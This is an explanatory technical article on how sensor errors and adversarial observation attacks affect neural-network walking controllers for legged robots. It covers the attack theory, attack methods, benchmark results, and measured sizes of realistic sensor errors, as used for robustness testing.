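# Sensor errors and adversarial attacks on the controllers of walking robots

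## What a walking controller senses and how it acts on it

A walking robot's controller is the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands. On four-legged and humanoid robots, it is now often a neural network that learned to walk in simulation, which Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *PROOF* as the leading approach to legged locomotion. The network relies only on its readings, so if they are wrong, it can move the legs in a way that would suit a different situation, and the robot may fall. Glass, a shiny floor or a slipping foot can cause such errors by accident. Someone could also introduce them deliberately, which engineers call an adversarial attack. Robotics researchers attack their own controllers this way to find weaknesses before the robot encounters them in the field. Both kinds of error affect the controller through the same input, a new list of numbers it receives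 at every control step.

### One control step

Learned walking controllers typically produce 50 outputs a second. Encoders measure the angle of every joint, and an inertial measurement unit (a gyroscope and an accelerometer) measures how the body rotates and accelerates. Engineers call these readings of the robot's own body proprioception. No sensor reads the body's tilt or travelling speed directly, so a program called the state estimator infers them from the inertial readings and the motion of the legs. Some robots also carry a depth camera or a LiDAR (a scanner that measures distance with laser light) to collect data on their surroundings, called exteroception. For each output, the robot's software combines all this data into one list of numbers, the observation, and a neural network turns that list into a target angle for each joint.

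The network does not set the force of the motors. A second and much simpler controller does that, by a rule that appears in *GS-Playground* (2026), a paper on a simulator for robot learning, as two lines:

q_target = q_default + k_a · a

τ = k_p · (q_target − q) − k_d · v

Here a is the network's output for one joint, k_a is a fixed scale, and q_default is the joint's angle in a normal standing pose. The measured joint angle is q, the measured joint speed is v, and the torque, or turning force, is τ. The k_p term acts like a spring between the joint and its target, and the k_d term acts like a damper. Engineers call this rule a proportional-derivative (PD) controller. Zhang, Klemm and colleagues (2026) run it 400 times a second on their robots in *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding*, so the torque updates eight times for each network output.

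The PD rule uses only joint angles and joint speeds. An error in sensing the body's tilt or the shape of the ground can therefore reach the motors only through the target angles, which the PD controller tracks in the same way whether they are good or bad.

Researchers call an error added to the observation a perturbation. It does not change the robot's true state until the controller acts on it. If a level robot has a false tilt reading, for example, it begins to tip only when its legs push to correct for that tilt. The next observation then combines the real effects of that push with any remaining sensor error.

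### The observation vector

*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the full observation of two controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot with three motors in each leg, made by the Swiss company ANYbotics. The blind controller uses only proprioception, while the perceptive controller also uses terrain data.

| Entry | Numbers | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Command: forward, sideways and turning speed | 3 | Operator or navigation software |
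| Gravity direction | 3 | State estimator |
| Body velocity, linear and angular | 6 | State estimator and gyroscope |
| Joint positions | 12 | Encoders |
| Joint velocities | 12 | Encoders |
| Previous joint targets | 12 | The network's last output |
| **Blind controller, total** | **48** | |
| Height samples of the ground | 208 | Height map |
| Earlier joint positions, velocities and targets | 72 | Stored readings |
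| Gait phase | 13 | Internal stepping clock |
| **Perceptive controller, total** | **341** | |

The controller receives the body's tilt as the gravity direction, a vector of length 1 that points straight down, written in the robot's own axes. For a level robot, it is (0, 0, −1). If the body pitches by 10 degrees, one of the zeros becomes about ±0.17 and the −1 becomes about −0.98. Turning on the spot doesn't change the vector, so it gives the controller roll and pitch but not compass heading.

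Linear velocity is the least reliable of the body readings. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if the position estimate drifts by 1 cm within one 20-millisecond step, the velocity computed from it is wrong by 0.5 m/s. They removed linear velocity from the input of the controller that runs on the robot. Wang and colleagues also leave it out on the Go2, a small quadruped from the Chinese company Unitree, which shortens the input from 48 numbers to 45. They train part of the network to estimate the velocity instead.

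Humanoids use nearly the same list of inputs as quadrupeds. For a robot with n joints, the list has 12 + 3n entries, which gives 48 for the quadruped ANYmal and 99 for the Unitree G1, a humanoid that *Watch Your Step* (Heyrman, Li and colleagues, 2026) controls through 29 joints. The list includes the network's previous output, so an abnormal joint target caused by a perturbation is fed back as an input one step later, even if the perturbation has ended.

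The 208 height samples make up three fifths of the perceptive controller's observation. Miki, Lee and colleagues, who designed that controller in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022), sample the ground at 52 points around each foot, on five circles with radii from 8 to 48 cm. A single snapshot of the legs gives little information about the ground, but the stored joint readings provide a short history that shows, for example, that a foot stopped earlier than it should have. Blind controllers, such as the recent *SleepWalking* (2026), rely on such histories to infer the terrain.

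### Height maps

A height map, or elevation map, is a grid over the ground around the robot in which each cell holds one height. Heyrman and colleagues use a grid of 1.6 by 1.0 m with 5 cm cells, which makes 693 heights. To build the map, software repeatedly takes a cloud of points from a depth camera or LiDAR and uses the estimate of the body's position and tilt to convert each point into a frame fixed to the ground. Each point then updates the cell in which it lands. Miki and colleagues blend old and new values much as a Kalman filter does, a standard method that weights measurements by their reliability. The software then looks up the heights around the robot's present position and passes them to the network. Miki and colleagues' map refreshes 20 times a second and their network runs 50 times a second, so two or three control steps in a row use the same map.

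The software uses the position estimate twice, once to store a terrain point and again to look it up. A constant offset cancels out, but drift between the two steps leaves an error. This matters most for the ground under the body, which a forward-facing sensor measured a moment ago but no longer covers. Tilt errors work differently. One degree of false pitch puts a point one metre ahead about 1.7 cm too high or too low.

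Estimators that use the legs to track the robot's position assume that a foot on the ground stays still. On slippery or soft ground this assumption fails, so the estimated position drifts and the map shifts with it. One fault can therefore corrupt both the body readings and the terrain readings. According to *Now You See That* (Sun, Su and colleagues, 2026), drift harms humanoids more than four-legged robots because accumulated map errors put the feet in the wrong place and a humanoid has a smaller stability margin.

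Some hazards don't appear in a height map even without drift. In *What the Elevation Map Cannot See*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) scanned a floor with four objects on it. The box stood out in the map, the bottle was hard to tell from noise, and neither the phone nor the water spill showed.

### Depth images

Other controllers skip the map and pass the camera's depth image, whose pixels give distances, straight to the network. *CReF* (Hao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this on a humanoid with images of 64 by 48 pixels, refreshed 20 times a second. Without a map there is no stored terrain to drift, and *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) notes that this also avoids the mapping software's delay. However, a forward-facing camera does not cover the ground under the feet, and each new image lacks whatever has moved out of view. *CReF* adds a recurrent unit, a memory that carries information from step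 to step, for moments when a single image does not settle the shape of the ground.

Depth images also differ more between simulation and reality than heights do. A simulator traces rays to perfect geometry, while a real stereo camera compares two pictures and leaves holes wherever a surface has no texture or is visible to only one lens. Sun, Su and their co-authors pass each simulated image through eight operations that imitate such faults, including holes, dead pixels and noise that grows with distance, and delay the images by two to four frames. Hao and colleagues add no artificial faults in training, and their humanoid still walked through real scenes with strong reflections. It is unsettled how much simulated damage a depth controller needs.

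Several designs fall between the two. *DPL* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to rebuild a height map from five recent depth images and the body readings, without a position estimate. Zhang and colleagues still use a position estimate to join successive views, but a small network first cleans each view and attaches an uncertainty to every height. *GuideWalk* (2026) uses a map for the ground beneath the robot and a depth image for what lies ahead.

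### Training in simulation

Nearly all of these networks learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) placed thousands of simulated robots on slopes, stairs and rough ground and gave each a reward at every step. The reward is a weighted sum of nine terms, which mostly reward matching the commanded speed and penalise things like high torques and collisions. The training algorithm adjusts the network to raise the expected sum of future rewards, E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where γ is slightly below 1 so that later rewards count for less. Heyrman and colleagues set γ to 0.99, which makes a reward one second away count for about 60 percent of an immediate one. A fall ends the attempt and forfeits every reward that would have followed. Rudin and colleagues'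 training took under four minutes on one graphics processor for flat ground and twenty for uneven ground. Harder tasks still take far more computation, and Zhang and colleagues report about 60 processor-days for their ANYmal controllers. The algorithm optimises an average over the situations that the simulator happens to produce, so a rare run of errors that topples the robot hardly affects the result.

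Domain randomization widens the range of those situations. The simulator varies its physics and sensor noise at random, so that the real robot looks like one more variation. Rudin and colleagues drew ground friction between 0.5 and 1.25, pushed the robots every ten seconds, and added noise at levels measured on the real machine. Heyrman and colleagues extend this to the terrain data. They shift the sampled heights by up to 5 cm for a whole episode, add up to 10 cm of noise to each point, and insert occasional large spikes in the velocity reading to imitate a faulty state estimator. This noise covers some error patterns much better than others. If a reading's error has a random sign at every step, the chance that it keeps one sign for half a second is about 1 in 17 million. Offsets that last a whole episode cover the opposite extreme, but Shi and colleagues suspected that plain randomization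 seldom generates the errors in between, which vary slowly and in time with the gait.

Teacher-student training splits the problem in two. The teacher learns by reinforcement learning with information that only a simulator has, such as the exact terrain, the friction and the forces on the feet. The student receives only what the real robot's sensors can supply, with noise added, and learns to reproduce the teacher's actions. In the version of Miki and colleagues the student also has to reconstruct the true terrain from its noisy input, and the training minimises

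‖student's action − teacher's action‖² + 0.5 · (reconstruction error)

The teacher can thus learn to walk without bad data, and the student can learn to handle bad data without learning to walk from scratch. Because the student is trained on squared error, if two different terrains produce identical readings, its best answer is the average of the teacher's two actions, weighted by how often each terrain came up in training. That average may suit neither terrain. A memory of past readings reduces the problem, since two terrains are less likely to produce identical histories than identical single readings. Newer variants train teacher and student at the same time, as in *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), and Hao and colleagues use no teacher at all.

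### What terrain data adds and what it risks

A blind controller gets no information about an obstacle until the robot touches it. It reacts well to uneven ground, but *CAP* (2026) lists gaps, high steps and hurdles as things it cannot anticipate. A perceptive controller can prepare for such obstacles. The map that Zhang and colleagues give ANYmal reaches about two metres ahead of the body, so at 1 m/s the robot has two seconds, or a hundred control steps, to shorten a stride or lift a leg. A false height in the map can affect the robot's movements for the same hundred steps before any foot touches that spot. Miki and colleagues photographed one case on a reflective metal floor, which appeared in the map as a trench. Their robot walked on without falling because its network had trained on corrupted maps and includes a gate, a component that sets how much of the terrain data passes through.

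The main designs, all in active development in 2026, were blind controllers, controllers with classical or learned height maps, and controllers that take raw depth. Yao and colleagues add a colour camera to detect hazards that have no height. Wang and colleagues' controller drops the camera data and falls back on proprioception alone once a gate classifies the images as unreliable. The design determines which readings can go wrong and for how long, but every design depends on sensor readings, since even a blind controller acts on an estimated tilt.

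Every sensor has some error, which a walking controller can tolerate up to a point. Shi and colleagues propose measuring a robot's worst-case robustness by the mildest sequence of errors that makes it fall.

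## Defining the attack and computing the worst errors

To find the mildest errors that topple a robot, researchers need a rule for which errors count and a method for identifying the worst ones. Later work has largely adopted the rule that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) set out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They are a different group from Zhang, Klemm and colleagues, who built the ANYmal controllers with a learned map.

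### The attack as a decision process

The definition starts from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step control. At each step, the system is in a state s and the controller picks an action a. The system moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the controller receives a reward R. For a walking robot, s contains the true tilt, speeds, joint angles and ground, and p describes the physics.

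The 2020 paper adds an attacker, written ν, and an allowed set B(s), which contains the false readings that the attacker may send when the true state is s. One step then runs as follows:

1. The robot is in the true state s.
2. The attacker picks a false reading ŝ from B(s).
3. The controller π receives ŝ and picks an action with the probabilities π(a | ŝ).
4. The physics moves the robot on from s, and the reward also depends on s.

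This model is called a state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP. In the experiments, B(s) contains every reading in which no single number is off by more than a limit ε. The attacker can therefore apply the full error to all the numbers at once and jump from one extreme to the other between steps. A narrower set could allow errors only in tilt. Limiting how fast an error may change requires adding the previous error to the state, because B(s) depends only on the present state.

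The model also assumes that the controller would receive the complete state if nobody interfered. A walking robot's controller never does, because a blind controller gets no terrain data and no robot measures friction in advance. Researchers still apply the same definition to the observation vector, so the errors affect observations that were already incomplete.

Unlike a false sensor reading, a push changes the robot's motion, and the sensors report the result correctly. Researchers model pushes as a game in which an opponent applies forces, and they model changes in mass or friction by taking the worst-case p from a set. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, point out that a controller facing a fixed opponent that pushes still has an ordinary decision problem, because it receives the true state. If a fixed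 attacker falsifies the readings instead, the controller has to work out the true state from a history of unreliable readings, which is a much harder kind of problem.

### A pendulum with a faulty tilt sensor

An inverted pendulum, a pole balanced on its lower end, is the simplest relative of a standing robot. Suppose it obeys

θ″ = 10θ − 15(θ + ε) − θ′

where θ is the true lean in degrees, θ′ is how fast the lean changes, θ″ is the acceleration, and time is in seconds. The term 10θ is gravity, with a strength that suits a pole about a metre long. The controller pushes back with a strength of 15 times the tilt reading, which is the true lean plus an error ε. The last term is damping. Collecting the terms gives

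θ″ = −5θ − θ′ − 15ε

Without an error, the pole behaves like a damped spring and returns to upright. The error acts like a push of strength 15ε that arises only because the controller responds to the sensor reading.

If ε stays at 3°, the pole comes to rest where −5θ − 15ε = 0, at a lean of 9° away from the side that the error indicates. If ε swings as a sine wave with angular frequency ω, the lean swings too, and its size is the size of the error times

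15 / √((5 − ω²)² + ω²)

This factor, the gain, is 3 for a constant error. It peaks at 6.88 when ω is about 2.1 radians per second, or one cycle every three seconds, and falls towards zero for fast errors. A sine-wave error of 3° at that peak frequency thus produces a lean of up to 20.6°.

A worse error still is −3° whenever the pole moves in the positive direction and +3° whenever it moves back, so that the controller always pushes in the direction of the swing. The successive peaks are 13.4°, 19.9°, 23.0° and 24.6°, approaching 26°. No error that stays within 3° can tip this pole further if it starts upright and at rest.

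| Error, never larger than 3° | Resulting lean |
|---|---|
| Fresh random value 50 times a second | about 1.2° (typical) |
| Sine at 10 radians per second | 0.5° |
| Constant | 9° |
| Sine at 2.1 radians per second | 20.6° |
| Switches sign whenever the swing reverses | 26° |

The timing of the error matters as much as its size, and a controller that performs well on the error in one row may do worse on another. With a factor of 40 instead of 15, the constant error causes a lean of only 4°, but the worst sine now causes 22°. Testing only constant offsets would make this change look like an improvement.

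### What the theory says

The switching rule for the pole uses only the present direction of motion. This is an example of a general result. For a fixed controller, the strongest attacker needs no memory and no randomness. Controller and physics together act as one machine that takes in a false reading and produces the next state. The attacker's "action" is the false reading, and its reward is the controller's reward with the sign reversed. That is an ordinary Markov decision process, and such problems always have a best solution of this simple form. Zhang and colleagues (2020) give the value that the controller can still collect from state s under the strongest attacker:

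V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here γ is again the discount on later rewards. A program can solve the equation by starting from any guess for V and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Each pass multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99 about 460 passes are enough to make it a hundred times smaller. This method requires a computer to list all the states, which is impossible for a robot with 48 continuous readings, so the practical attacks below approximate the answer.

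Choosing the best controller is harder than choosing the best attacker. The 2020 paper demonstrates this with a machine that has three states and two actions, staying and moving on to the next state. Moving on earns one point in state 1, staying earns one point in states 2 and 3, and the other choices earn nothing. With γ = 0.99, a controller that scores at every step collects 100 points in total. It can do this easily from any starting state if the readings are correct.

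The attacker can now report any state as any other. If it reports state 2 when the machine is in state 1, and state 1 otherwise, the controller that was perfect without the attack collects nothing. A controller that ignores its readings and chooses between staying and moving on with equal probability collects 50 from every starting state. One that always stays collects 100 from states 2 and 3 but nothing from state 1, and one that always moves on collects 33 or 34 from any state. From state 1, the random controller therefore beats every deterministic one, which cannot happen in an ordinary decision process.

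No controller without memory is best from every starting state, either. To collect 100 from state 2, a controller must stay regardless of the sensor reading. It then collects nothing from state 1, where choosing by coin flip would have collected 50.

The 2020 paper left open whether giving the controller memory would remove the problem. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) uses the same machine to prove that it would not. The attacker can send identical readings from states 1 and 2, so a controller that stays put has the same record in both cases. A best controller does exist if the starting state, or the probability of each possible starting state, is known.

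Memory can still help a great deal against a particular attacker. Zhang and colleagues (2021) computed an exact best route through a grid with a target and some traps, without a neural network, and then let an attacker report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one. The controller following this route repeatedly walked into a trap. A controller with eight internal memory states, computed against the same attacker, got almost the full reward.

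The benefit of memory is less certain when the attacker adapts to it. In a two-step game that Kaplowitz and colleagues constructed, the controller's value fell from 0.25 to 0 when both sides gained memory. In a shortened version of the Atari game Freeway, the value rose from 0.759 to 0.817, compared with 0.857 with no attacker. Their exact method takes 20 to 30 times longer for every two extra time steps, which makes it impractical for a walking robot, whose controller runs 50 time steps a second.

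The third main result of the 2020 paper limits the damage. An attacker can act only through the controller's choice of action, so if no allowed false reading changes that choice much, the robot follows nearly the same path as before. In symbols, the largest loss of value from any state is at most

α · max over s and over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)), with α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max

D is the total variation distance, which is 0 when two sets of action probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. R_max is the largest absolute reward for a single step.

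This bound is a weak guarantee. With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times R_max, while the total loss can never exceed 200 times R_max. The bound is therefore informative only if the action probabilities differ by less than about one percent across the whole allowed set. It also ignores timing. In the pendulum, a 3° error changes the controller's push by the same amount in a constant offset as in the switching attack, so the bound does not distinguish the two. It has mainly been used in controller design, where it justifies a training penalty on controllers whose output changes sharply with small changes in the readings.

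### How the attacks find bad errors

Random noise can be generated from the error budget alone. Its errors are independent, so most of them cancel. Suppose that one joint target were a weighted sum of the 48 readings of ANYmal's blind controller, with weights of equal size, and let one unit be the shift caused by one reading at its full error. Random errors would typically shift the target by 4 units, while full errors that each have the same sign as their weight would shift it by 48. For the 341 readings of the perceptive controller, the shifts would be about 11 and 341 units. Real networks are not weighted sums, but the arithmetic suggests why noise tests overstate the robustness of controllers with many inputs.

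Gradient attacks look for those matching signs. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per reading, that states how much a chosen quantity changes when that reading changes slightly. A one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, works as Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) describe in *RoAd-RL*, a paper on a benchmark for attacks and defences:

õ = o + ε · sign(∇L)

A program feeds the observation o into the network and computes a loss L, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from its original choice. It then calculates the slope of L with respect to each reading and shifts each reading by the full ε in the direction that raises L. Because the slopes change as the readings shift, a stronger version takes many small steps and clips the result to the allowed range after each one. *RoAd-RL* uses ten steps of ε/10. Both versions need the network's weights.

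The maximal action difference (MAD) attack from Zhang and colleagues (2020) belongs to this family. It searches for the reading that changes the action most, starting with slight random noise because the slope is zero at the true reading. A large change in action is not always harmful, though. In the pendulum, errors of +3° and −3° change the push by the same amount, so MAD's objective does not favor the sign that increases the swing.

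Critic-based attacks use a critic to choose the sensor error. A critic is a second network, usually left over from training, that estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward after action a in state s. The attack repeatedly computes the action the controller would take on the current false reading, uses the critic to estimate Q for that action in the true state, and shifts the reading to lower that estimate. It requires the controller's weights and a good critic.

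Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the most common training algorithm for walking controllers, learns V(s), the value of being in a state, rather than Q. Minimising V over false readings finds a situation that would be bad if it were real, but that reading may not make the controller choose a bad action in the robot's actual situation. The Robust Sarsa attack instead trains a new Q estimate from recorded runs of the finished controller, with a penalty that keeps the estimate from changing sharply when the action changes slightly.

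Learned attackers drop the gradients through the controller altogether. Zhang and colleagues (2021) used the fact that the best attacker solves an ordinary decision problem and handed that problem to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm:

1. A second network receives the true state and outputs an error for every reading.
2. A program clips the errors to the allowed set and adds them to the readings.
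3. The controller acts on the false readings, and the simulator moves the body.
4. The attacker's reward is the controller's reward with the sign reversed, and the algorithm adjusts the attacker's weights to raise it.

The attacker does not change the controller's weights or need to know them. It does need many simulated runs of the controller and, during the attack, the true state at each step.

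This approach becomes slow when there are many readings to falsify. A later attack, PA-AD, learns only which action would be worst, then uses a gradient step to find readings that produce it, as Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) explain in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*. Against the perceptive ANYmal controller, it would have to choose 12 numbers instead of 341, but it would again need the controller's weights.

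### Scores on simulated bodies

Researchers first compared these methods on simple jointed bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, HalfCheetah is a flat two-legged runner, and Ant has four legs. The score is the total reward for one attempt, mostly for moving forward. The table gives the average scores from 2021 for ordinary PPO controllers, with an ε of 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d, and 0.15 for the other two.

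| Attack | What it needs | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3,167 | 4,472 | 5,687 | 7,117 |
| Random noise | Error budget | 2,101 | 3,007 | 5,261 | 5,486 |
| Critic-based | Weights and training critic | 1,464 | 3,424 | 4,934 | 5,761 |
| MAD | Weights | 1,410 | 2,869 | 1,759 | 1,836 |
| Robust Sarsa | Weights and recorded runs | 794 | 1,336 | 268 | 489 |
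| Learned attacker | Simulated runs and true state | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |

A negative score means the body moved backwards. On Ant, random noise lowered the controller's score by 7 percent, while the learned attacker made it run backwards under the same limit on the change to each reading. The difference is even clearer for the simulated humanoid in the 2020 paper, which has 376 readings. Its controller scored 5,271 without an attack, 5,648 under random noise, and 884 under a combination of Robust Sarsa and MAD.

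We can conclude little about real robots from these numbers. The limits apply to rescaled readings, so 0.15 is not an angle, and the attacker falsifies all the readings at once, with no separate limit on how suddenly the errors change. A low score can also mean that the body slowed down rather than fell. The same method has since been applied to humanoids and to hardware, where Shi and colleagues used a learned attacker against a real ANYmal.

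The ranking in the table is also less certain than it appears. A learned attacker's strength depends on its training, and Andam and colleagues tested how much. They trained controllers for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d with six defences and ran 2,328 attackers against each one, where earlier studies had used 30 to about 200. The attackers differed in method and in training settings such as the learning rate. For PA-AD, the best settings against one defence were mostly not the best against another.

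Robust Sarsa, from 2020, produced the lowest score in 10 of the 18 combinations of body and defence, the learned attacker of 2021 in 7, and PA-AD in one. On one hardened Walker2d controller, the learned attackers lowered the score only to 4,701, while Robust Sarsa lowered it to 1,624. Testing with the learned attackers alone would have made that controller's worst score look almost three times as high. The full set of attacks took about 8,300 processor-hours per body, which would make the tests hard to repeat on a robot with hundreds of readings.

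### Attacks and benchmarks from 2026

The *RoAd-RL* library by Mohan and colleagues provides a more uniform test that needs less computation. It can combine any attack with any defence, and they ran 192 combinations on a simulated moon lander and a highway driving task, but none on walking robots. They average the score over several error sizes and divide it by the score without an attack, so 1.0 means no harm.

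On the lander task, an SAC controller kept 0.97 of its unattacked score under the one-step gradient attack and 0.59 under the ten-step version. A DQN controller on the same task did worse under the one-step attack (0.79) than under the ten-step one (0.85). On the highway task, nearly all the undefended controllers stayed close to 1.0. A poorly trained PPO lander scored above 1.0 under attack because the errors happened to help it, so these ratios are hard to interpret without the unattacked scores. Several defences did more harm than the attacks. One that replaced suspicious readings with the last trusted one lowered the DQN lander's ratio from 0.79 to about −2.

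Another line of work asks how strong an attack should be at each moment. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a narrow bridge. Large errors in open terrain leave time to recover, but the same errors on the bridge make the crossing impossible, and a controller in training learns nothing from a task that it cannot do. They call an attack α-reward-preserving (this α is a fraction between 0 and 1, unrelated to the constant in the bound above) if a controller adapted to it can still reach

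Q_attack ≥ Q_worst + α(Q_clean − Q_worst)

Q_clean is the highest future reward achievable without an attack, and Q_worst is the highest achievable under the strongest allowed attack. With α = 0.6, at least 60 percent of the gap between them must remain achievable.

To apply this, they train a critic that also takes the size of the error as an input. At each step, a program tries 40 sizes and picks the largest one that keeps the predicted reward above the threshold. A gradient through the critic and the controller then sets the direction of the error. On a fixed HalfCheetah controller, lower values of α led to larger errors and lower scores, as intended. They tested only HalfCheetah and used the attack mainly for training. Walking also has moments when errors are especially dangerous, such as when one foot carries the whole robot, so the idea should transfer, but they did not show this.

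The attacks described so far need either the controller's weights or the chance to run it many times. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked controllers without either. These controllers were trained to do a task while obeying a safety rule, such as a speed limit, and the researchers had only 20 recorded runs of each one's normal, safe behaviour. They built three models from the recordings and from practice in a matching simulator. One predicts the next reading, another scores how far a predicted reading departs from those in the safe runs, and the third stands in for the unknown controller. They searched for harmful errors using only these models, then applied the errors to the real controller.

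In 12 of 15 combinations of task and error size, this attack caused more rule violations than random errors did. In 7 of those 12, it also beat attacks that had access to the target's own critics. Recordings of a different controller for the same task worked about as well as recordings of the target, with a median ratio of 1.03 between the resulting violation counts. In the driving task, the number of violating steps per run rose from 0.01 to 11.93 while the task score fell only from 256.5 to 246.7, so anyone who monitored only the score would have missed the attack.

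The attack was also tested on a small wheeled robot that drives around an indoor track by camera. With the attack, 17 of 19 runs ended off the track. None of the 5 runs with random errors of the same size did, nor did any of the 20 runs without errors. A legged robot has more ways to fail because it must balance as well as steer, but its controller takes in different readings, and this experiment does not show how well recordings would work for attacking one.

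### Who could cause such errors

All of these attacks change numbers between the sensors and the network, which in practice requires access to the robot's software or to the link that carries its data. Fan and colleagues state this assumption. They inserted the errors on the workstation that ran their robot's controller, as if someone had compromised the perception software, and did not try to fool the camera itself. Zhang and colleagues (2020) also mention an attacker who intercepts data on its way to the controller. Someone with that much access could often simply command the motors directly. Falsifying readings makes more sense for an intruder who controls only one component, such as the mapping program, or who wants the fall to look like an accident.

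Physical interference needs no access to the software. Security researchers have shown that sound can disturb some inertial sensors and that outside light can disturb LiDARs and depth cameras, but there is much less evidence for walking robots. A learned attacker sets dozens of errors separately, 50 times a second, based on the true state, and outside interference gives far less control. An inertial disturbance also passes through the state estimator, which changes it before it reaches the controller.

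Even crude errors can do harm if they repeat at the right frequency. In the pendulum, the slow sine ignores the pole's motion, yet it reaches about four fifths of the worst possible lean. An ordinary fault that repeated every three seconds would do the same. For this reason, the 2020 paper treats its attacker as a model of worst-case measurement error as well as of a hostile person. If a search finds the true worst case, no error inside the allowed set can do more damage, whatever causes it. The relevance of this result to a real robot depends on how closely the allowed set matches the errors of its sensors.

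## How large realistic sensor errors are

An error budget puts numbers on the set B(s) by specifying which readings may be wrong, how large the errors may be, how fast they may change and how often they may occur. Engineers can set these limits by comparing each reading with a more accurate measurement, such as motion capture, in which fixed cameras track markers on the robot. A budget needs more than a maximum error, because errors within the same 3° limit tilted the pendulum by anywhere from 0.5° to 26°.

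### Four shapes of error

Three kinds of error add up in a reading at step t:

reading = true value + b + dₜ + nₜ

The bias b stays constant for a whole run, for example when a sensor is mounted slightly crooked. The drift dₜ changes slowly, so a budget can limit its change per step: |dₜ₊₁ − dₜ| ≤ r. The noise nₜ takes a new value at each reading. A dropout can't be written as a term in this sum, because the sensor returns no reading and the software has to substitute zero, the last value or a guess.

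A reading can drift if the robot has nothing to check it against. According to *Multi-IMU Sensor Fusion for Legged Robots* (2025), one inertial unit, joint encoders and foot contact sensors are enough to recover roll, pitch and velocity. *Iterated Invariant EKF for Quadruped Robot Odometry* (2026) shows that inertial and leg data do not determine position or heading. The robot can keep correcting its tilt estimate using gravity, but its position error can grow for as long as it walks.

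### Joint encoders

Shi and colleagues left the encoders out of their attack on ANYmal because they judged the errors of modern encoders negligible compared with those of the state estimator, citing an encoder manufacturer's web page. Typical figures for encoder resolution support this judgement. *OmniCalib* (Lu, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a calibration method for humanoids, uses a reference encoder resolution of 0.1°, and an error of that size at the hip moves the foot of a 0.8 m leg by 1.4 mm. Leaving encoders out also prevents the attack from succeeding through joint errors that no working robot has.

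An encoder that resolves 0.1° can still have a zero point that is off by 1°. *Contact-Constrained Lower-Limb Joint-Offset Calibration for Humanoid Robots* (Lu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) estimated these offsets on two humanoids made by AGIBOT. The robots changed posture with both feet planted. If the zero points are right, the computed position of one foot relative to the other stays constant, so the offsets can be estimated from any variation. The largest estimates were 1.0° on one robot and 1.4° on the other. These estimates are not exact, since the one for a hip joint had a standard deviation of 1.05° over three sessions.

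A robot cannot easily notice an offset in its joint encoders. In a simulated reaching test in *OmniCalib*, offsets of 1.25° to 2.2° in the leg joints put the feet 25 to 29 mm off target, while the error calculated from the biased joint readings was under 3 mm. Offsets also corrupt position estimates that rely on the legs. On a recorded walk, Lu and colleagues found 1.04 m of false height for each degree of error in the hip pitch joints, about the height gained by walking 60 m up a 1° slope. Encoder errors also reach the motors through the PD rule, even if the network ignores them.

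None of this shows that offsets cause falls. Lu and colleagues also ran a walking controller in simulation with offsets of 3°. The robot strayed more than a metre from its reference path, but all 35 trials ended upright. These trials did not include an attack on the controller. A sensible budget for a humanoid would include a constant offset of about 1° per joint that the attacker cannot change from step to step. For a freshly calibrated quadruped, leaving encoder errors out of the budget is easier to justify.

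### Rotation rate and tilt

Measured gyroscope errors on walking robots are hard to find, and most published figures are assumptions made for training. *Learning Locomotion on Discrete Terrain via Minimal Proximity Sensing* (2026) describes uniform noise of ±0.2 rad/s (±11.5° per second) as common. An error that large is plausible as vibration from foot impacts but not as a constant bias. An uncorrected bias of that size would add 3° to the tilt estimate in 0.26 seconds, and state estimators usually estimate the bias and subtract it.

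Shi and colleagues compared ANYmal's state estimator with motion capture on flat indoor ground and found tilt errors that peaked at almost 3°. They add that the errors tend to grow considerably on uneven or slippery ground and when something pushes the robot. One reason is that an accelerometer measures gravity and the body's acceleration together. If the body accelerates forward at 0.5 m/s², the apparent direction of gravity shifts by 2.9°, which the estimator has to distinguish from real tilt.

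Other robots give figures of the same order:

- On a real Vision60 quadruped, *Proprioceptive-only State Estimation for Legged Robots with Set-Coverage Measurements of Learned Dynamics* (2026) reports rotation errors between 0.9° and 2.0° on two walks of about 52 m, depending on the estimator.
- For a small simulated biped, *CoCo-InEKF* (2026) reports about 0.03 rad, or 1.8°, during dancing.

These figures are averages over a run, so the peaks are higher, but they also include heading error, which doesn't affect the gravity vector. The reference measurement can be wrong too. *PRIME* (2026), a method for reconstructing robot motion from recordings, attributes a roll discrepancy on a Unitree Go2 to imperfect calibration of the motion capture. Imperfect calibration could also explain a constant part of ANYmal's 3°. The 3° is best treated as a peak on an easy floor, which a robot might exceed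 on a wet one.

A 3° pitch error on a level robot changes the gravity vector its control network receives from (0, 0, −1) to (±0.052, 0, −0.999), because sin 3° = 0.052. The network has learned to respond to this change as a real lean, even though it is small next to joint speeds of several radians per second.

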